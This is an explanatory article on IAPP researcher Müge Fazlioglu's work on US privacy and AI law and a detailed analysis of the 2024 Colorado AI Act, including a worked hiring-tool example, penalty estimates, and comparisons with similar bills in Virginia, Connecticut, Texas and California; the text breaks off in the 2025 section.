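# Müge Fazlioglu, the Colorado AI Act and US state AI legislation

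## What has Müge Fazlioglu written about state AI law?

Müge Fazlioglu is Principal Researcher for Privacy Law and Policy at the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). She writes mainly about US federal and state privacy bills and European data protection law. Some of her work touches on state AI law, but she has no known bylined article on the Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205), which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024. The Act was the first broad state law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Colorado replaced it in May 2026, before its requirements took effect. Fazlioglu's colleagues have written most of the IAPP's work on state AI bills.

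The IAPP is based in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. Its *Privacy Notice* describes it as a membership association for professionals in privacy and data protection, AI governance and "digital responsibility". It trains and certifies them, and publishes news, legislative trackers and research reports for them. Its editors state that "The IAPP is policy neutral" in a note above *A view from DC*, a December 2026 opinion column by Zweifel-Keegan, the association's managing director in Washington. In keeping with this, Fazlioglu's reports compare and count laws and seldom argue for or against one. Most of her readers have to comply with the laws she describes. Some are legislators, and a Wyoming legislative committee has IAPP's *US State Comprehensive Privacy Laws Report* (2023) among its papers.

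Fazlioglu has a law degree from Marmara University, a master's in European law from Stockholm University and a doctorate in law and social science from Indiana University, Bloomington. According to her IAPP biography, her dissertation examined the risk-based approach to privacy in the EU and the US, and the role of information sensitivity in managing risk. A risk-based law scales its duties to the harm an activity could do, so a company that handles medical records has more duties than one that keeps a mailing list. The EU's AI Act and the Colorado AI Act both apply this idea to AI, with their heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems.

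### Why the states legislate

US states may regulate business within their borders unless Congress overrides them, which it has mostly not done on privacy and AI. Rice and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *Federal and State Privacy and AI Legislation in 2026*, count dozens of AI bills in Congress, very few of which became law. The notable exception they give is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent. In the previous two years, nearly every state had introduced at least one AI bill. Privacy legislation had earlier followed the same pattern. California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in 2018, and 18 more states had one by the end of 2024, while federal bills repeatedly failed.

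Fazlioglu used a count of bills to explain the federal deadlock on privacy. In IAPP's *Bipartisan consensus in U.S. federal privacy lawmaking* (2023), she sorted the privacy bills introduced in Congress since 1 January 2021 by whether they included preemption, which lets a federal law displace stronger state laws, or a private right of action, which lets individuals sue a company without waiting for a regulator. She found seven bills with preemption, five of which had only Republican sponsors. Another count found 28 with a private right of action, nearly all of which had only Democratic sponsors. One bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022, had both clauses and support from both parties, but it did not pass.

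The four consumer privacy bills with bipartisan support in Congress at the time had neither clause. Fazlioglu concluded that each party might have to give up its favourite provision to get a federal law. The four bills only partly support that conclusion, because they were also narrow. One would make manufacturers tell buyers that a device contains a camera or microphone, and such a bill has little need to displace state law.

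She ended the article by discussing AI. Several members of Congress were then arguing that a privacy law had to come before AI legislation. One of them, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado, said that privacy legislation would underpin trust in AI. Congress passed no such law, but states legislated in that order. Colorado, Connecticut, Virginia, Texas and California had all enacted comprehensive privacy laws before 2024.

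### Her work on federal AI policy

Fazlioglu's contributor page credits her with *US federal AI governance: Laws, policies and strategies*, an IAPP article that she wrote around mid-2023 and updated that November. It surveys executive orders, acts of Congress and agency guidance. It mentions city and state AI laws in only half a sentence, because she judged federal policy the better guide to national strategy.

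In the article, Fazlioglu predicted that, at least in the short term, AI regulation in the US would consist more of working out how existing laws apply than of passing new ones. Her best example is automated credit decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires a lender that turns down an applicant to give specific reasons, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had announced that this holds even when the decision comes from a "black-box" model. A lender that cannot explain what its model did may not use the model for that decision. (The 2024 Act would have required a statement of reasons in other fields too, such as hiring and housing.) Her forecast held up well for Congress, but for the country as a whole it held for about a year, until Colorado passed a statute written specifically for AI.

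Fazlioglu returned to federal policy in the US chapter of IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, a series on five jurisdictions. The chapter, which carries her byline, is dated February 2024 but covers a White House memorandum and a Treasury report from March. She writes that the US has no general AI statute and that regulation has mainly taken the form of guidelines and standards from federal agencies and self-regulation by industry. Her strongest example of self-regulation is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Her only sentence on the states is "Numerous states have also proposed and, in some cases, enacted AI laws." She does not name Colorado, whose legislature did not pass SB 24-205 until 8 May 2024.

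In 2025 the IAPP published a new edition of the series under the same title, *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*. Its contents list has a heading for "State-level regulation" under the United States, which the 2024 chapter lacked. The online version of the new chapter names C. Kibby, Richard Sentinella and Antony Hilton as contributors, but not Fazlioglu. They called Colorado the first state to enact comprehensive AI regulation focused on algorithmic discrimination. Readers could easily attribute that statement to Fazlioglu, because the new chapter keeps some of her text almost word for word, including most of the opening sentence and the account of the field's beginnings at Dartmouth College, and her contributor page still listed a work of this title in November 2025.

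### What consumers think of automated decisions

For the IAPP's *Consumer Perspectives of Privacy and Artificial Intelligence* (February 2024), Fazlioglu compiled existing surveys by the IAPP, the Pew Research Center, KPMG, Brookings and others rather than running a new one. She sorted the results by setting, from voice assistants to banking. She does not discuss state bills in it.

Still, some of the findings are relevant to what those bills would regulate. In a Pew survey, people split about evenly on whether social media companies may use AI to personalise what they see, but a clear majority found it unacceptable for AI to determine who is eligible for public assistance. This gives some support to laws that cover only high-stakes decisions. Another study in her synthesis is less favourable to the state AI bills, which rely heavily on transparency. Researchers in Germany found people willing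 to trade transparency for small gains in effectiveness when algorithms help with health care decisions.

The survey findings on trust conflict. In a survey for Forbes Advisor, 65% of respondents said they were likely to trust a business that uses AI. In Pew's May 2023 survey, 70% of Americans who had heard of AI had little or no trust in companies to use it responsibly. Fazlioglu calls the findings inconclusive, which seems right because the two surveys used different questions.

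She drew on the report for an op-ed in Infosecurity Magazine, *Overcoming the AI Privacy Predicament*, which lists automated decision-making based on large amounts of personal data among the public's worries. The op-ed gives 57% as the share of people in a Brookings survey who expected AI to harm privacy, but the report gives 49% for that survey and 57% for a separate question in the IAPP's own survey.

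### The state privacy report and the "Denver effect"

The closest she has come to writing about Colorado is in a report on privacy law, IAPP's *US State Comprehensive Privacy Laws Report* (October 2024). It compares 19 state statutes clause by clause, covering whom they bind, which rights they give consumers and what they require of businesses. The report adjusts raw numbers where they would be misleading. For example, Maryland and Delaware both apply their laws to companies that handle the data of 35,000 residents, which is 0.6% of Maryland's population but 3.4% of Delaware's.

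The page on Colorado lists the state's recent privacy measures, including the country's first rule that treats neural data as sensitive. It also mentions "the Colorado AI Act passed earlier this year" and advises readers to watch for a "Denver effect" in other jurisdictions. The phrase plays on the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules to countries outside the EU. The report therefore raised the possibility early on that other states would copy Colorado, but it did so in half a sentence and didn't describe the Act's contents or estimate how likely the copying was. Fazlioglu may not have written that sentence, since the report has no byline and its contact page lists her with Andrew Folks, C. Kibby and Joe Jones.

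Fazlioglu is the only credited author of the next edition, *US State Comprehensive Privacy Laws Report 2025* (Fazlioglu, 2025). It reports that no new state passed a comprehensive privacy law that year and that eight states had amended theirs by the middle of the year. She also discussed the attempt in Congress to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The House approved this moratorium as part of a budget bill, but the Senate struck it on 1 July 2025. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, interprets the Senate vote as a clear rejection of the federal effort. Fazlioglu was more cautious. She saw support and opposition "both across and within parties", and expected a similar fight if Congress took up preemption of state privacy laws.

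This is the most direct thing she is known to have signed about state AI law, and it concerns who may regulate, not what the rules should be. Her caution has proved justified, since the White House again asked Congress to preempt state AI laws on 20 March 2026, according to the law firm Vorys (2026).

She has written little else on state AI law. Her contributor page, as of November 2025, lists about seventy entries going back to 2019. Those on AI cover the EU's AI Act, federal policy, consumer attitudes and training models on scraped web data. None has Colorado in its title, and no signed piece by her on SB 24-205 has been found since. The *US Federal Privacy Legislation Tracker* (Fazlioglu, 2025) covers bills in Congress, and the IAPP tracks state AI bills separately. David Botero and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan signed the IAPP's analysis of the 2026 state sessions, *Five AI trends in the 2026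 US state legislative session*.

Readers can cite Fazlioglu on why Congress deadlocks over privacy, on federal AI policy up to early 2024, on consumer attitudes, and on state privacy law as of 2025, but not for a view on whether the Colorado AI Act was a good law or why the state gave it up. The "Denver effect" should be credited to the IAPP's research team.

### From profiling rules to AI bills

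Her privacy reports explain where many of the Act's mechanisms came from. Most state privacy laws already regulate automated decisions as "profiling", which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their finances, health or behaviour. According to the 2024 IAPP report, 17 of the 19 laws let consumers opt out of certain profiling. The exceptions are Iowa's and Utah's. The right usually covers profiling that leads to decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects", and the 2024 Act defined a consequential decision in nearly the same words.

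States differ on whether the right still applies when a human takes part in the decision, which affects how much it protects people. In January 2025 Fazlioglu moderated a web conference on this and other differences between the states, with Danielle Dobrusin of the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth and Matthew Reisman of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank. The slides, IAPP's *Synthesizing US state privacy law* (2025), list seven states, including Texas, where the right covers only solely automated processing, so a company can avoid it by having an employee approve each result.

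Colorado's privacy rules close part of that gap with three tiers of human involvement. Consumers can opt out when the processing is solely automated or when a human merely reviews it. They cannot opt out when a human weighs the data or the output and has the power to change the result. Anyone drafting an AI law must likewise decide how large a part a system has to play in a decision before the law applies.

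The other forerunner is the data protection assessment. Before a company processes data in a way that carries a heightened risk to consumers, it must document the benefits, the risks and the safeguards that reduce those risks. Most of the 19 laws require one, though Iowa's and Utah's again do not. Virginia's and Colorado's statutes already count "unlawful disparate impact" on consumers among the risks of profiling that call for an assessment. The impact assessments and the ban on algorithmic discrimination in later AI bills go only a little further.

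Minnesota's privacy law of May 2024 lets consumers opt out of profiling. They can also contest its result and learn what they could have done to get a different decision.

Privacy law still leaves large gaps, as the comparison in the IAPP's 2024 report shows. Colorado's privacy act does not count job applicants as consumers, and every state in the report except California exempts data about employees, so the profiling rules leave out almost all hiring, one of the main worries behind the AI bills. Banks are largely exempt too, because a federal law covers their data. A company that does business in Colorado comes under the privacy act only if it handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers, or at least 25,000 if it also makes money from selling data. The duties fall on the company that decides how to use personal data, so a developer that builds and sells a scoring tool may have no duties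 to the people the tool scores. An opt-out helps only those who know about it and use it, and it doesn't show whether a system treats one group worse than another.

Lawmakers have tried to fill these gaps both with separate AI statutes and by widening the privacy laws. A CIPL (2024) paper from the month Polis signed SB 24-205 already presented the privacy laws' rules on automated decisions as a body of AI regulation for the private sector. In 2025, Connecticut and Montana extended their opt-outs to decisions that are not solely automated. According to Perkins Coie's *Privacy Law Recap 2025*, Connecticut also gave consumers a right to challenge some profiling results and required a separate impact assessment for profiling used in significant decisions.

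Enforcement may be moving in the same direction. Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026* (2026) describes limits on profiling as a de facto way for state attorneys general to regulate AI through enforcement, and they need no new statute to use them. Colorado's attorney general has been able to enforce such limits since the state's privacy act took effect in July 2023, including while the legislature rewrote the AI law.

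## What did the Colorado AI Act of 2024 require of developers and deployers?

The duties in the 2024 Act never applied. They were due to start in February 2026, and Colorado later moved the date to 30 June, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler recounts in *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The duties that replaced them start on 1 January 2027. The new law keeps several parts of the old one, including documentation from developers, notice to consumers, correction of wrong data and human review, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

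Suppose the Act had taken effect on schedule, and a Colorado company with 200 employees then bought a tool that ranks CVs. Under the Act, the tool's vendor is a developer and the company is a deployer. In the company's first hiring round with the tool, 200 men and 200 women apply, all of them Colorado residents. The tool selects 60 of the men (30%) and 36 of the women (18%), and a recruiter interviews only those 96 people.

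### Which systems the Act covered

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), as signed, defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Most of the duties applied only to high-risk systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision has a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident gets education, employment, a financial or lending service, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or a legal service. The bill as introduced also listed criminal justice remedies and essential goods and services, which legislators removed, according to the law blog Byte Back. Unlike Colorado's privacy act, the AI Act had no exception for job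 applicants.

The CV tool is a substantial factor even though it does not choose whom to hire. The Act used that term for anything an AI system generates that assists in a consequential decision and can alter its outcome. It expressly included any prediction or recommendation about a person that serves as a basis for the decision. Applicants whom the tool ranks low never reach the recruiter, so the ranking can alter the outcome. Here the Act went further than the opt-out in Colorado's privacy rules, which depends on how much say a human has in the decision.

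The Act excluded systems intended to perform a "narrow procedural task" and systems that detect patterns in decisions, as long as the latter were not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without sufficient human review. It also excluded a longer list of everyday technologies, such as calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers, spam filters and databases, as well as chatbots whose use policy forbids discriminatory or harmful content. The exclusion for technologies on this list did not apply if they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a Future of Privacy Forum brief by Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024), suggests that the sponsor included the list for clarity and to win support, since such technologies would not ordinarily influence these decisions much.

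The vendor's best chance of avoiding the Act's requirements would have been to argue that its tool performed a "narrow procedural task", a phrase the Act did not define. A tool that only copies dates and job titles from CVs into a table might qualify, but one that ranks people by merit probably would not.

### Was the gap algorithmic discrimination?

The Act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that results from the use of an AI system and disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. These characteristics included sex, race, age, disability, limited proficiency in English, reproductive health and veteran status. The definition excluded the use of a high-risk system solely for a company's own bias testing, or solely to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

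As Rice and colleagues read it, "treatment or impact" appears to cover disparate impact, so a neutral-looking practice can count as discrimination if it harms one group much more than others. Nobody in the example set out to disadvantage women, but their rate of 18% is only 60% of the men's rate, which is enough to raise the question of disparate impact.

The impact also had to be "unlawful", a word the Act did not explain. Rice and colleagues think its use may mean that the sponsor wanted to apply existing civil rights law to AI without expanding it. The main federal law on job discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It prohibits disparate impact in employment and applies to AI hiring tools as it does to any other selection procedure, according to an article in the National Law Review. An employer can defend a procedure with such an impact by showing that the procedure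 is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The gap might be lawful if the tool favoured applicants with a licence that the job requires, and more of the men held one. The employer would find it harder to defend the tool if it marked people down for career breaks.

The Act set no numerical threshold for any of this. Under a common rule of thumb from federal guidelines of 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The tool fails that test, but the guidelines are losing official support. The law firm NT Lakis reports in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* that the Justice Department, in an opinion of June 2026, found the guidelines' framework inconsistent with Title VII. According to another National Law Review article, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also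 planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026.

Sample size matters too. If the tool's underlying rates for men and women were equal, a gap this wide would occur by chance in about one in 200 hiring rounds of this size, but in about one in six rounds with only 50 men and 50 women.

Colorado let each company choose its own measure of bias as long as it carried out and documented the required assessment. Some advocates thought this gave companies too much room to declare their own systems fair. New York City's law on hiring tools, by contrast, prescribes how companies must audit them. Rice and colleagues note that critics fault that law for imposing undeveloped standards or the wrong metrics.

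### The duty of reasonable care

The Act did not ban algorithmic discrimination outright. Instead, developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from any risk of it that they knew about or could reasonably have foreseen. Rice and colleagues conclude that this probably ruled out strict liability, under which a company is liable for a bad result however careful it was. They expected enforcers to consider the circumstances, industry standards, and whether the company's precautions were proportionate. An overview from the National Association of Attorneys General therefore overstates the Act when it describes discriminatory results as unlawful in themselves.

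For developers, the duty covered only risks from the "intended and contracted uses" of a system. The signed text does not apply this limit to deployers, although Rice and colleagues do. The vendor in the example sold its tool for ranking applicants, so its duty covered bias in hiring. If the employer had used the same scores to choose whom to lay off, the vendor could have argued that it never sold the tool for that purpose, but the employer's duty would still have applied.

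### What the vendor owed

The vendor had to give the employer enough information to use the tool properly and assess it. This included a general statement of the tool's foreseeable uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses, a high-level summary of the training data, and the tool's purpose, intended benefits and limitations, including foreseeable risks of discrimination. The vendor also had to document how it had evaluated the tool before selling it, how it had examined its data sources for bias, what it had done to reduce the risks, and how a person should monitor the tool in use. If the vendor had trained the tool on the CVs of people hired by mostly male engineering firms, the employer should have been able to recognize the risk of bias from these documents.

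The vendor also had to give the employer, as far as feasible, whatever the employer needed for its own impact assessment, such as a model card (a short description of a model and its test results). The vendor had to publish a summary on its website of the types of high-risk systems it offered and how it managed the risks of discrimination, and update the summary within 90 days of any substantial modification.

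A developer that learned of a problem after the sale had up to 90 days to disclose the risk to the attorney general and to all known deployers and other developers of the system. The 90 days began when the developer's own testing showed that a system in use had caused algorithmic discrimination or was reasonably likely to have done so, or when a deployer sent it a credible report of such discrimination. If an employer had told its vendor that a hiring tool discriminated against women, the vendor would have had to warn its other customers, some of which might have had too few applicants to notice the problem. According to Rice and colleagues, the Connecticut bill on which Colorado modelled its own had no such duty to alert the attorney general.

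Developers could withhold trade secrets and information that would create a security risk if disclosed. The attorney general could require a developer to hand over its documentation within 90 days, and the documentation was exempt from the state's open records law.

The Act also treated anyone as a developer if they deliberately changed a system in a way that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. An employer that retrained the tool on its own past hires might therefore have become a developer too.

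### What the employer owed

The employer's duties began with a risk management policy and programme. The employer had to name the principles, processes and staff it would use to identify, document and reduce the risks of discrimination, and it had to review the programme regularly. The programme had to be reasonable in light of a recognised framework, the company's size and complexity, how it used its systems, and the sensitivity and volume of the data. A company of 200 people could presumably have done less than a national bank. The two frameworks named in the Act were the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

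The employer also had to complete an impact assessment for the tool, repeat it at least once a year, and do so again within 90 days of any substantial modification. As far as the information was reasonably available, the assessment had to cover:

- the tool's purpose, intended uses and benefits
- any foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination and the steps taken against them
- the categories of data going in, the outputs, and any data used to customise the tool
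- the metrics for performance, and known limitations
- transparency measures, monitoring and safeguards for users

An employer could use one assessment for several comparable systems, or rely on an assessment done under another law if it was reasonably similar. The employer had to keep the records for at least three years after it last used the tool. It also had to review each system every year to check that the system was not causing algorithmic discrimination. A comparison of 60 men with 36 women would belong in that review, though the Act did not require one.

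Before the decision, the employer had to notify all 400 applicants that it was using a high-risk system and describe in plain language the system's purpose and the kind of decision it would affect. It also had to tell them about any right to opt out of profiling under Colorado's privacy act, though job applicants have no such right. On its website, the employer had to publish a summary of the systems in use, how it managed their risks, and the information it collected.

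The employer also had to tell the 304 applicants whom the tool did not put forward several things: the principal reasons for the decision, how and how far the tool had contributed to it, what type of data the tool had processed and where the data came from. They had to get a chance to correct wrong personal data, such as a degree that the tool had missed. They could also appeal, unless an appeal was not in the person's best interest, for example because delay could endanger a life. The appeal had to include human review if technically feasible, which rereading a CV clearly is. The Act did not set a deadline for deciding appeals.

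If the employer discovered that the tool had caused algorithmic discrimination, it had to notify the attorney general without unreasonable delay and within 90 days. It is hard to say when that period would have begun here, because a spreadsheet can show a gap between men and women, but deciding whether the gap is unlawful requires legal judgment. An employer had some reason to put off that decision.

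Companies also had to tell consumers when they were dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person. This duty applied to all AI systems meant to interact with consumers, whether or not they were high-risk. A chatbot that schedules interviews, for example, would have needed such a notice.

### Smaller deployers and regulated industries

The Act had no threshold for revenue or volume of data, so it applied to many companies that privacy laws do not cover. It exempted some deployers with fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees from the requirements for a risk management programme, impact assessments, annual review and a website statement. To qualify, a deployer could not train the system on its own data, and the system could not continue learning from that data after the purchase. The deployer also had to use the system only in ways the developer had disclosed, and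 give consumers any comparable impact assessment the developer had supplied.

The employer in the example is too big for the small-business exemption. A company with 40 employees and the same tool could have skipped the internal paperwork, but it would still have owed applicants reasonable care, notice, reasons, correction and an appeal. Rice and colleagues trace the exemption to concerns that small businesses have limited resources and often buy hiring tools off the shelf. They contrast it with the Federal Trade Commission's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using off-the-shelf AI without adequate testing or monitoring.

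Other exemptions mostly depended on whether another regulator already covered the matter. Insurers automatically counted as compliant if they were subject to Colorado's existing law on insurance algorithms. Banks and credit unions counted as compliant only if their regulators' rules on high-risk AI were at least as strict as the Act and required them to audit for discrimination. Systems with federal approval were exempt. Some work on contracts for the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and NASA was also exempt, unless it involved systems for decisions about jobs or housing. Anyone who relied on an exemption had to prove that it applied.

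### The presumption and the defence

Carrying out these duties also gave a company some protection in a case brought by the attorney general. The court would presume that a developer or deployer had used reasonable care if it had met the requirements of its section of the Act and any rules the attorney general had added. According to Byte Back, the drafters wanted to encourage companies to deal with risks in advance. The presumption was rebuttable, so the attorney general could still try to prove that the company had not used reasonable care. Useful evidence would have included an impact assessment that recorded the gap between men and women, if the employer then changed nothing for a year.

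A company that had violated the Act had an affirmative defence if it could prove that it had discovered and cured the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) or an internal review. It also had to prove that it otherwise complied with a recognised framework for managing AI risk. The employer might have had this defence if it had found the gap in its annual review, stopped using the rankings and had a recruiter reread the rejected CVs.

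For this defence, the signed text requires compliance with the NIST framework "and" ISO/IEC 42001, with another recognised framework at least as strict as the Act, or with one that the attorney general has designated. Summaries by Byte Back and by the law firm Akin Gump, in *Colorado Enacts Groundbreaking AI Consumer Protection Legislation* (2024), mention the NIST framework but not the ISO standard as a basis for the defence. For the risk management programme, by contrast, the text joins the NIST and ISO documents with "or". The difference may have been a drafting slip, but a company relying on the defence could not safely have assumed so.

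### Enforcement and penalties

Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. District attorneys, who share the power to enforce the rest of Colorado's consumer protection law, could not, and individuals could not sue under it. A rejected job applicant could still sue under other laws such as Title VII. The Act's presumption and defence would not have applied in that lawsuit, although the employer could have tried to use its records as evidence of good practice.

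A violation counted as an unfair trade practice under the state's consumer protection law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado Revised Statutes 2024* (2024) sets the penalty at up to $20,000 per violation and counts a separate violation for "each consumer or transaction involved". The maximum is $50,000 where the violation is against an elderly person. At the ordinary rate, the employer's exposure could have looked like this:

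| Failure by the employer | Possible number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No notice before the decision | 400 applicants | $8 million |
| No reasons after rejection | 304 rejected applicants | $6.08 million |
| No reasonable care to prevent discrimination against women | 24 (the shortfall against the men's rate) to 164 (all rejected women) | $480,000 to $3.28 million |
| No impact assessment | 1 missing document to 400 applicants | $20,000 to $8 million |

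The ranges in the last two rows are wide because the statute does not specify which consumers are "involved" in a failure of care or a missing document. The attorney general would presumably have argued for the higher count.

In 2018, civil penalties were limited to $2,000 per violation and $500,000 for a related series of violations, according to LegalFix's text of *§ 6-1-112. Civil penalties* (2018). A 2019 law raised the limit per violation tenfold, and the 2024 provision has no general cap on a series.

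The Colorado Supreme Court held in *State of Colorado v. Center for Excellence in Higher Education, Inc* (2023) that a judge, not a jury, decides these claims and that the state does not have to prove that anyone suffered a loss. The state had sued CollegeAmerica, a career school, over misleading claims about matters such as graduates' pay, and more than 10,000 students had seen its wage figures. The trial judge imposed $3 million in penalties, which the Colorado Court of Appeals upheld in *Colorado v Center for Excellence* (2025). That is far below $20,000 per student, but the conduct predated the 2019 increase, and the total is six times the old $500,000 cap, for six proven claims. The case is therefore a poor guide to what a judge would have ordered the employer to pay.

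## How did similar bills fare in other states from 2024 to 2026?

No other state appears to have enacted a broad law like the 2024 Act. Lawmakers in at least 11 other states proposed similar bills, but only Virginia's legislature is known to have passed one, and the governor vetoed it. Texas and Connecticut eventually enacted much narrower laws. California has passed many AI laws, but none is a general statute on algorithmic discrimination. The main measures in these four states were:

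| State and year | Measure | Who it covered | Standard for discrimination | Enforcer | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, 2024 | SB 2 | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI | Reasonable care | Attorney general | Dead: passed the Senate, no House vote |
| California, 2024 | AB 2930 | Developers and deployers of automated decision tools | Regular assessments for algorithmic discrimination | State officials | Dead: passed the Assembly, not the Senate |
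| Virginia, 2025 | HB 2094 | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, except where it affects people as employees | Reasonable care | Attorney general | Dead: passed, then vetoed |
| Connecticut, 2025 | SB 2 | Developers, integrators and deployers | Reasonable care | Attorney general | Dead: passed the Senate, no House vote |
| Texas, early 2025 | HB 1709 | Developers, deployers and distributors of high-risk AI, except small businesses | Reasonable care | Attorney general, plus some private lawsuits | Dead: gave way to HB 149 |
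| Texas, 2025 | HB 149 | Developers and deployers of any AI system | Intent to discriminate unlawfully | Attorney general | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California, 2025 | SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | None | Attorney general | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California, 2025 | Privacy agency's rules on ADMT | Businesses under the state privacy act | No general duty beyond existing law | Privacy agency and attorney general | Duties on ADMT start on 1 January 2027 |
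| Connecticut, 2026 | SB 5 | Employers and developers of hiring tools, among others | Existing discrimination law | Attorney general | Signed; first employer duty since 1 October 2026 |

### How the IAPP counts bills

IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* (2024), which lists David Botero and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan as contributors, first appeared six days after Polis signed the Colorado AI Act. It covers only cross-sectoral bills that bind private organisations. It excludes bills on government use of AI, bills that merely set up a task force, and sectoral bills such as those on hiring.

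IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026*, dated 3 March, classifies bills by scope (automated decisions, frontier and other general-purpose models, generative AI, or all AI systems). It also shows which of twelve types of duty, such as assessments or third-party review, each bill places on deployers, developers or distributors. The tracker lists eight types for Colorado's law, which covers automated decisions. Five apply to both deployers and developers, two to deployers alone and one to developers alone. Texas's HB 149 covers all AI systems but requires much less of companies, with only two types of duty.

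The entries don't show how demanding a duty is. Richard Sentinella and Zweifel-Keegan, who wrote the IAPP's review of the 2025 sessions, note that the tracker treats voluntary measures like mandatory ones. A bill that rewards companies for assessing their systems therefore looks the same as one that requires them to.

The chart has 55 rows for active bills, far fewer than other counts. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a Future of Privacy Forum report, counts 210 bills in 42 states in 2025. It includes sectoral bills and bills on government use that would affect vendors, but excludes changes to criminal law and bills on elections. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), an association of the legislatures, listed 1,033 AI bills that year. A bill like Colorado's appears in all three counts, a bill that covers only hiring tools appears in the Forum's and the NCSL's,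 and a bill that makes certain deepfakes a crime appears only in the NCSL's.

Even counts of "private-sector" bills differ. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan cite an NCSL figure of 589 such bills for 2025, up from 86 in 2023. Gluck and colleagues reviewed the NCSL's list and found only 295 bills that would put obligations on industry.

The number of state AI bills grew fast by every count. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills, reports fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by Engine, an advocacy group for startups, reports more than 1,500 in 2026.

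### 2024

An IAPP article from early 2024 sorted that year's private-sector bills into four categories. The broadest were bills against algorithmic discrimination, which nine states were considering: California, Connecticut, Hawaii, Illinois, New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island, Vermont and Washington. Most would have required regular impact assessments, internal safeguards, and notice to the people affected. Five states had bills that covered only automated employment decisions. Bills in Oklahoma and New York proposed an "AI Bill of Rights", including the right to know when one is dealing with AI. The remaining bills, in states such as Utah and Florida, set up working groups to study AI. Colorado was not on the list because its lawmakers had not yet introduced SB 24-205.

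None of the nine states enacted its broad bill, but some narrower bills passed. Utah enacted SB 149, which created an office of AI policy and made companies liable for some undisclosed uses of generative AI. Illinois enacted HB 3773, which covers AI in employment, in August 2024.

The IAPP's chart omits the Illinois law because it leaves out sectoral laws, but on discrimination the law is stricter than the 2024 Act was. According to Byte Back, it prohibits employers from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected class, whereas the Colorado Act required only reasonable care. Illinois workers can also sue after filing a charge with the state's human rights department. The law has applied since 1 January 2026, though in June the department postponed its proposed rules on how employers must give notice.

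Many people expected Connecticut to pass the first broad state AI law. Its sponsor, Senator James Maroney, led a bipartisan working group in which lawmakers from dozens of states compared their plans for AI bills. According to MultiState's *The Return of Connecticut’s SB 2*, his bill passed the Senate easily but stalled in the House when Governor Ned Lamont, a fellow Democrat, threatened to veto it. Lamont worried that regulation would drive AI startups to other states. Colorado went ahead with its own bill, which was largely based on Maroney's.

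California's AB 2930 would have required impact assessments of automated decision tools. It passed the Assembly but died in the Senate when the session ended in August 2024. Its sponsor, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, introduced AB 1018 the next year.

### 2025

Virginia came closest to following Colorado. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Virginia's Artificial Intelligence Bill Nears the Finish Line*, written before the governor vetoed HB 2094, describes the bill as the business-friendly counterpart of the Colorado Act. The bill kept Colorado's main duties, including reasonable care and appeals, but it required an impact assessment only before deployment or a significant update, rather than every year, and did not require companies to report discrimination to the attorney general. It gave people a right to appeal only if the decision used personal data they had not supplied.

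Virginia's bill also defined a "substantial factor" more narrowly, requiring that the AI system's output be used without human involvement or meaningful human consideration. A landlord who weighs a tenant-screening score against the rest of an application would probably have come under Colorado's law but not Virginia's. Virginia's maximum penalty was $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if wilful, compared with $20,000 in Colorado. Its attorney general could also give a company 45 days to fix a problem first. Virginia's bill was stricter in that it had no exemption for small deployers and required assessments to cover whether the system was valid and reliable.

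Despite these concessions, the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed the bill, and Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March 2025.

In Connecticut, Maroney tried again, vowing to "stay as close as possible to the Colorado bill". According to MultiState, his February draft covered more subjects than Colorado's law. It had duties for developers of general-purpose models and for "integrators", who build an AI system into their own product, as well as rules on sexual deepfakes. But several of its protections were weaker. People could appeal only if a decision rested on inaccurate data, and a company had to report discrimination to the attorney general only if it affected at least 1,000 consumers, so the employer in the CV example, with 400 applicants, would not have had to report any.

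Sentinella and Zweifel-Keegan call the 2025 bill much more expansive than Colorado's, while Gluck and colleagues describe the version the Senate passed as substantially pared back and focused on transparency. They probably disagree because the Senate cut so much from the bill before passing it. The House again did not vote on it.

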